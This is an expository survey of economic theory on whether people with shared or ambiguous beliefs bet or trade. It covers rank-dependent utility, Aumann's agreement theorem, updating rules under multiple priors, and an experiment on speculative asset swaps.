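In the model of Beissner and colleagues, the person who distorts the shared probabilities has *rank-dependent utility*. This person applies a weighting function T to the probability of doing at least as well as each payoff, then calculates expected utility. Unless T is convex, the resulting preferences generally violate the welfare theorem's assumption that preferences are convex.

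Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and T(0.01) = 0.05, so a person gives a one-in-a-hundred prize a weight of 0.05. Starting from 100, they will pay 0.02 for a contract that pays 1 if a particular state occurs, whichever state that is, and someone who uses the true probability will sell it to them. Buying one contract gives them one of 100 possible acts. The average of these acts pays 99.99 in every state, and the person considers it worse than each of them. The person also has no beliefs at 100 in Rigotti and colleagues' sense. To deter them from buying, every contract would have to cost nearly 0.05, so the 100 prices would add up to almost 5, while probabilities must add up to 1. The probability that everybody accepts is therefore not a shared belief of the kind the theorem needs.

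If the weighting function is convex, only full insurance is efficient. If it overweights both extremes, an efficient allocation can give this person the same amount in most states and more in a few, like a lottery ticket. *(No-)Betting Pareto Optima Under Rank-Dependent Utility* finds that when two people both distort a common probability, whether they bet depends only on their weighting functions, not on their concave utility functions for money.

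### When the total varies

If the total differs between states, somebody has to bear risk. Strzalecki and Werner (2011), in *Efficient Allocations under Ambiguity*, showed that a shared prior then no longer prevents people from betting on matters that leave the total unchanged. In their example, the total is the same in states 1 and 2 and lower in state 3. One person has maxmin preferences, with a circular set of priors around the equal distribution. The other has a single prior inside that circle, under which states 1 and 2 are not equally likely.

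Suppose the maxmin person holds equal amounts in states 1 and 2 and less in state 3. The worst prior is then the one that makes state 3 most likely, and by symmetry it gives states 1 and 2 equal probabilities. The risk in state 3 has therefore narrowed this person's beliefs to a single distribution. The other person disagrees about the relative odds of states 1 and 2, so the two bet on one state against the other.

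Strzalecki and Werner used *conditional beliefs*, the relative probabilities of states within an event where the total endowment is constant. If preferences are strictly convex and each person's conditional beliefs are the same at all acts that are constant within these events, then nobody bets within them if and only if everyone shares a conditional belief. A stronger form of agreement ensures that nobody consumes less when the total endowment is larger.

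### Large gains and many states

Echenique and Pourbabaee (2024), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, studied gains from betting large enough that everyone would still be strictly better off after losing a fraction ε of their new payoff in every state. If two people can make such a gain and there are d states, then at least one person's set of beliefs takes up at most ½e^(−cε√d) of the volume of all distributions, where c is a positive constant. They concluded that this person must be close to neutral towards ambiguity.

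Volume is a poor guide to ambiguity when there are many states. With 100 states, a person might exclude only the distributions that give some state a probability below one in a thousand. This person is unsure about almost everything, but the remaining distributions fill only 0.9⁹⁹ of the total volume, about 0.003 per cent. To infer ambiguity aversion from volume, Echenique and Pourbabaee assumed that the set of remaining distributions is equally wide in every direction. Their bound on its width then shrinks to zero as the number of states grows, but this happens even if ε is zero, so the shrinkage is not evidence about the gains from trade.

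### Is a bet between people who disagree an improvement?

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler question whether the efficiency in the theorem is desirable. If two people exchange an apple for a banana because their tastes differ, neither is mistaken. But suppose Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is two thirds, and Bill thinks it is one third. Each would bet a dollar against the other, yet at least one of them has the wrong probability.

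Their proposed criterion keeps the usual requirement that everyone involved prefer the trade according to their own beliefs. It adds that there must be a single probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it. Many trades between people who disagree meet both requirements. For example, an entrepreneur who gives her company a 90 per cent chance of success may sell half the profit to an investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent, because she wants to shed a risk that already exists. Both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate.

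A bet that starts from full insurance never meets this criterion. Under any single distribution the expected gains sum to zero, so at least one person has no positive expected gain, and a risk-averse person would not want such a bet. Every full insurance allocation is efficient by this criterion, however much people disagree, so efficiency no longer implies a shared belief. The theorem still describes which bets people would accept, but it is not a reason to encourage them. The criterion also does not imply that a bet should be cancelled once people have made it, since Ann and Bill would each rather keep theirs.

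The objection assumes that we can separate beliefs from tastes, but we can't always do this from trades alone. The people who hold 4 and 16 may both think the states equally likely but value money differently in each. Their bet would then look like a disagreement about probabilities, even though they were trading because of their tastes, as people do when they exchange an apple for a banana.

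## Does the theorem support the claim that rational people cannot agree to disagree?

Rigotti and colleagues' theorem is about people who have no private information. The best-known arguments that rational people cannot knowingly disagree are about people who have learned different things. The theorem is therefore relevant to those arguments only if we add a rule for how people change their beliefs when they learn something.

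### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities, a *common prior*, and then receive different private information. If their updated probabilities for an event, their *posteriors*, are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal.

An event is self-evident if everyone knows about it whenever it happens. A fact is *common knowledge* if some self-evident event has happened that guarantees it. Everyone then knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge of opinions therefore requires more than each person knowing the other's opinion.

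Aumann gave an example in which two people know each other's answers but the answers are not common knowledge. Four states are equally likely. Vera learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Will learns only whether it is 4. Both are asked for the probability that the state is 1 or 4. If the state is 1, Vera answers 1/2 and Will answers 1/3. Each knows the other's answer, because Will answers 1/3 in both of the states Vera considers possible, and Vera answers 1/2 whatever she learns. But Will cannot rule out state 3, where Vera would think the state might be 4 and Will's answer might be 1. Will therefore does not know that Vera knows his answer, so their answers are not common knowledge and the theorem allows them to differ.

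If they announce their answers in turn, the difference disappears. Will's answer of 1/3 rules out state 4 for everyone. Had Vera learned {3, 4}, she would now answer 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Will can infer that the state is 1 or 2. He then answers 1/2 as well.

In the proof, we split the self-evident event that guarantees both answers into parts, one for each thing Vera might have learned. She gives the same probability in every part, so this is also her probability given the whole event. The same reasoning applies to Will. With a common prior, Vera and Will must have the same probability given the whole event, so their answers are equal.

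### From disagreement to trade

Suppose a contract pays 1 if the state is 1 or 4, and Vera, before any announcements, offers Will 0.40 for it. She values it at 0.50 and he values it at 0.33, so both seem to gain. But Will would never sell in state 4, because he would know that the contract pays. If Vera had learned {3, 4}, she could buy only in state 3, when the contract is worthless, so she would not make the offer. Will can infer from her offer that the state is 1 or 2. He then values the contract at 0.50 and refuses.

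Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If expected-utility maximizers have reached a Pareto optimal division before receiving any private information, that information can never make it common knowledge that they would all prefer another division. Otherwise they could have agreed beforehand to switch to that division whenever the relevant self-evident event occurred. They would all have preferred this plan, so the original division would not have been Pareto optimal.

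The last step relies on *dynamic consistency*, which means that a person who will prefer a trade whatever they learn must also prefer it beforehand. It does not rely on a common prior. The earlier pair with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 had no mutually beneficial trades left after their bet, so private information cannot make it common knowledge that they have found another, even though they still disagree about the probability.

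When expected-utility maximizers start without risk, a common prior matters because it makes their starting allocation efficient. By the 2008 theorem, one shared belief does the same for people with other convex preferences. We still need to know whether their way of updating keeps the allocation efficient.

### Which ways of updating prevent trade?

Kajii and Ui (2007), in *Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty*, studied the *interim* stage, when people have their private information but do not yet know the state. They worked backwards from posteriors to the priors that could have produced them. A distribution is *compatible* with someone's posteriors if conditioning it on anything they might learn gives one of those posteriors. For people with Bewley's incomplete preferences, a division is efficient at the interim stage exactly when it would have been efficient before they received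 any private information, had their priors been the compatible distributions. For people with maxmin preferences, this condition is sufficient but not necessary for interim efficiency.

Martins-da-Rocha found a necessary and sufficient condition for ruling out trades that everyone would welcome whatever they learned, and it covers convex preferences in general. There must be one distribution compatible with everybody's interim subjective beliefs, in the 2008 paper's sense. It serves as a common prior, though perhaps nobody ever held it. To rule out trades that people would welcome only after one particular message, that distribution must generally also give every message a positive probability.

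An urn illustrates what can go wrong. It holds one small red ball, one large red ball and four black balls, with at least one black ball of each size. (This is an example of Kajii and Ui's with a different story.) Lena and Max have maxmin preferences and the same set of priors, which contains every distribution that fits the description and every average of these. Red has probability 1/3 under every prior in the set. Somebody draws a ball and tells Lena its size but tells Max nothing.

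Suppose Lena updates every prior by Bayes' rule. If the ball is small, her probability that it is red ranges from 1/4, if three of the black balls are small, to 1/2, if only one is. The range is the same if the ball is large. Max still puts the probability at 1/3, which lies within Lena's range, so they do not bet if both start from full insurance. Kajii and Ui proved this for maxmin people in general, provided that each person's payoff is the same in all the states they still consider possible.

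The result can fail if people's initial holdings are risky. Suppose neither Lena nor Max is averse to known risks. Lena holds an act that pays 1 on red and 3 on black, and Max holds one that pays 3 on red and 1 on black. Before Lena learns the size, she values her act at 2.33 and Max values his at 1.67. These add up to the fixed total of 4, so no trade helps both. Once she knows the size, she judges her act by the highest probability of red, 1/2, and values it at only 2. She would now accept a sure 2.10 in exchange for it, leaving Max with a sure 1.90, which he also prefers to his act. They trade whatever size she learns, even though she has updated every prior correctly.

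Lena has violated Galanis's axiom of *Weak Forward Consistency*. The axiom says that if two acts f and g pay the same outside some event, and a person likes f at least as much as every mixture of f and g, then they must still like f at least as much as g after learning that the event has happened. The axiom is equivalent to updating subjective beliefs by Bayes' rule. Before Lena learns the size, her beliefs at her act include all her priors, so Bayes' rule would give her probabilities for red ranging from 1/4 to 1/2. After she learns it, her only belief at that act is that red has probability 1/2.

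If everyone satisfies the axiom, there is no speculative trade from any efficient division that gives everyone a positive amount in every state. If even one person violates it, Galanis showed how to construct an expected-utility partner with whom that person would trade. So the axiom is exactly what must be added to the 2008 theorem to rule out speculative trade. The requirement is demanding, and Galanis cites an experiment with Ellsberg urns in which participants violated dynamic consistency.

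One way to be consistent over time is to have a *rectangular* set of priors, which contains every combination of the person's possible probabilities for the messages with their possible posteriors. Lena would then have to consider probabilities of red from 1/4 to 1/2 before the draw, even though she knows from counting two red balls out of six that the probability is 1/3.

### Trade between people who share priors

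Lena might instead use *maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the priors under which her information was most probable. A small ball is most probable if three of the black balls are small, so she puts the chance of red at 1/4. If the ball is large, the same reasoning gives 1/4. Max, who has learned nothing, says 1/3. Both answers are common knowledge because they do not depend on the draw. Lena and Max began with identical priors, all of which gave red a probability of 1/3, but now they will bet on red at any price between 1/4 and 1/3.

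Private information is not essential to this result. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva (2010), in *Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors*, gave an example in which two people receive the same information. In a version where every state has a positive probability, the message they receive has a probability of 0.10 under a prior they share and 0.45 under each person's own prior. Both discard the shared prior because it made the message less likely. One then gives an event a probability of 0.89, and the other gives it 0.11. If they had updated all their priors, their ranges of probabilities for the event would have met at 0.50, the posterior from the shared prior, and they would not have bet.

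The 2008 theorem about betting also assumes a single exchange between people whose initial wealth is certain. Werner (2016) dropped this assumption in *Speculative Trade under Ambiguity*, where traders with a common set of priors repeatedly trade a dividend-paying asset. He reproduced the prices and trades of a 1978 model by Michael Harrison and David Kreps, in which traders disagree about the dividends and pay extra for the chance to resell. Holding the asset is risky, so two people with the same set of priors can have different beliefs if they hold different amounts.

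In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026), Alice and Bob trade after a public report, and their preferences involve no ambiguity. Both are expected-utility maximizers who assign probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to three states. A scientific panel reports that the true distribution is either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Neither trader has a model of how the panel arrives at its reports, so Bayes' rule does not apply. Each adopts whichever distribution is closer to their prior, but they measure distance differently, so Alice chooses the second and Bob the first.

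Alice and Bob each started with 5 in every state. Both now prefer to divide the total of 10 so that Alice gets 5.30 in state 2 and 4.81 otherwise, and Bob gets the rest. The gains are tiny, worth about 0.006 to Alice and 0.003 to Bob, so a small fee would stop the trade. Their two distance measures give the same result when they learn that an event has happened or that its probability lies in some interval. But they don't share a view of how reports arise. Aumann's common prior includes such a view, because it covers the information people might receive as well as the outcomes they care about.

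### "They do not bet, so they agree"

People who have already made every bet they want will not bet again, and people whose sets of priors merely overlap may never begin. The bets on offer matter too. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Agreeable Bets with Multiple Priors*, described two people who have no prior in common but cannot find a single event to bet on. One has every prior on the line from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the other has only (0.3, 0.25, 0.45):

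| Event | First person's range | Second person's probability |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.30 |
| State 2 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.25 |
| State 3 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.45 |

The two people would bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it exceeded the other's highest, which never happens here. Betting against a state is the other side of the same bet, so that doesn't help. They can still trade, because the first person is sure that states 1 and 2 are equally likely and the second thinks state 1 is likelier. Suppose the second person wins 1 from the first in state 1, loses 1 to the first in state 2, and pays the first 0.02 in every state. The second person expects to gain 0.03, and the first expects to gain 0.02 under every prior. Anyone who offered them bets on only one event at a time would wrongly conclude that they had a belief in common.

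This cannot happen when each person has a single probability distribution, because two different distributions assign different probabilities to at least one event.

New information can also remove a bet without creating a shared prior. Suppose Max distrusts the description of the urn and thinks that a quarter of the balls of each size are red. Before the draw, he and Lena would bet at any price between 1/4 and 1/3. After Lena learns the size and updates every prior, her probabilities for red range from 1/4 to 1/2. The information has made her less sure about red, and Max's probability is still 1/4, so they no longer have a bet to make.

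### "They disagree, so they should bet"

Vera and Will had different posteriors but still could not trade, because her willingness to buy gave him a reason not to sell. A difference in posteriors creates an opportunity to trade only if it remains after each person considers what they can infer from the other's offer.

People may not bet even when their posteriors are common knowledge and have no number in common. In another example from Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva, two people share just two priors. One prior divides the probability equally between states 1 and 3, and the other divides it equally between states 2 and 4. The first person learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Either way, this person's only posteriors for the event {2, 3} are 0 and 1. The second person learns nothing and has the single posterior 1/2. If they have maxmin preferences, the first person uses probability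 0 to evaluate a bet on the event and probability 1 to evaluate a bet against it, and so refuses both at any price. Whether they bet depends on whether the intervals from each person's lowest posterior to their highest overlap, and here they do because 1/2 lies between 0 and 1.

When people do want to bet, the earlier objection to saying they "should" still applies, because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

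### "Lasting disagreement shows different priors or irrationality"

Aumann's theorem supports the claim for people who each have a single prior and update it by Bayes' rule, provided that their disagreement is common knowledge. It gives the claim less support when people have sets of priors. Kajii and Ui proved that if the compatible priors overlap and people's ranges for an event are common knowledge, then nobody's lowest probability can exceed anyone else's highest. The ranges can still differ. For example, Lena can keep saying "between 1/4 and 1/2" while Max keeps saying "1/3", even if they have the same priors and the same rule for updating.

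Maximum-likelihood updating is the harder case. Under it, Lena says 1/4, Max says 1/3, and they bet. There is a good argument that Lena is irrational. Before the draw, she would pay 0.32 for a contract on red. After learning the size, whatever it is, she would sell the contract for 0.26, and so lose 0.06 for certain. But a maxmin person who updates every prior would do the same, since she would value the contract at her lowest probability, 1/4. If a sure loss proves irrationality, Lena is irrational under both rules, although she bets against Max from full insurance only under maximum-likelihood updating. She could avoid the loss by foreseeing the sale and not buying, or by sticking to her original plan. Galanis's result allows for sticking to the plan, because he lets a person's preferences after learning something depend on what they chose before.

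Alice and Bob are difficult to classify. They share a prior about the outcomes, and neither makes an obvious mistake. Dominiak and colleagues show that nearly any way of updating fits Bayes' rule if we can freely choose the person's beliefs about messages. Saying that Alice and Bob must have had different priors about what the panel's reports mean therefore tells us little more than that they disagree.

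In the Harrison and Kreps model, traders who learn the true distribution of dividends eventually stop overpaying. But Werner found that when traders share ambiguous beliefs, the ambiguity may remain even after learning, and the bubble may last forever.

### Trade in an experiment

People also trade when none of these explanations applies. Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, matched 250 online participants in pairs, with one person owning a red asset and the other a blue one. The winning colour, which was equally likely to be red or blue, paid $10 and the other paid $2. Each participant received a private signal about the winning colour that was right 70 per cent of the time. The two could swap assets if both agreed, at a cost of $2 each.

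A participant whose signal favours the other asset expects it to be worth $7.60 and their own $4.40, so a swap looks profitable even after the fee. But a partner who swaps only on a bad signal about their own asset must have received the opposite signal. The two signals cancel out, so each asset is worth $6 on average and a swap offers no expected gain to offset the fee. No one should agree to swap, however risk-averse they are.

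In one task, participants chose what to do after each signal they might receive. In another, they chose what to do after each possible pair of signals, their own and their partner's:

| What the participant knows | Share willing to swap |
|---|---|
| Own signal favours the other asset; partner's signal unknown | 66% |
| Own signal favours the other asset; partner's favours one's own | 31.6% |
| Own signal favours one's own asset; partner's favours the other | 18% |

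The first two rows describe the same situation if the partner swaps only on a bad signal, but in the second row the participant does not have to work out the partner's signal. Magnani and Oprea attribute the drop of 34 percentage points to people ignoring what a partner's agreement implies. The last two rows give equivalent information, so the difference between them suggests that people give their own signals too much weight. Careless choices account for some of the rest. The results were similar among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try.

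The experiment is good evidence that people can trade without having different priors, because most participants were still willing to trade after the researchers told everyone the same odds. It is weaker evidence about Aumann's theorem, because participants chose once, without feedback, and could not exchange opinions until these became common knowledge. Magnani and Oprea mention an earlier experiment in which long experience substantially reduced such trade.

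The experiment cannot show whether ambiguity keeps people from betting, because all the probabilities were known and everyone started with a risky asset that they could exchange only for another risky asset. A test of the 2008 theorem would have to give people guaranteed payoffs, offer them bets on something like Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of colors, and measure their sets of priors separately.
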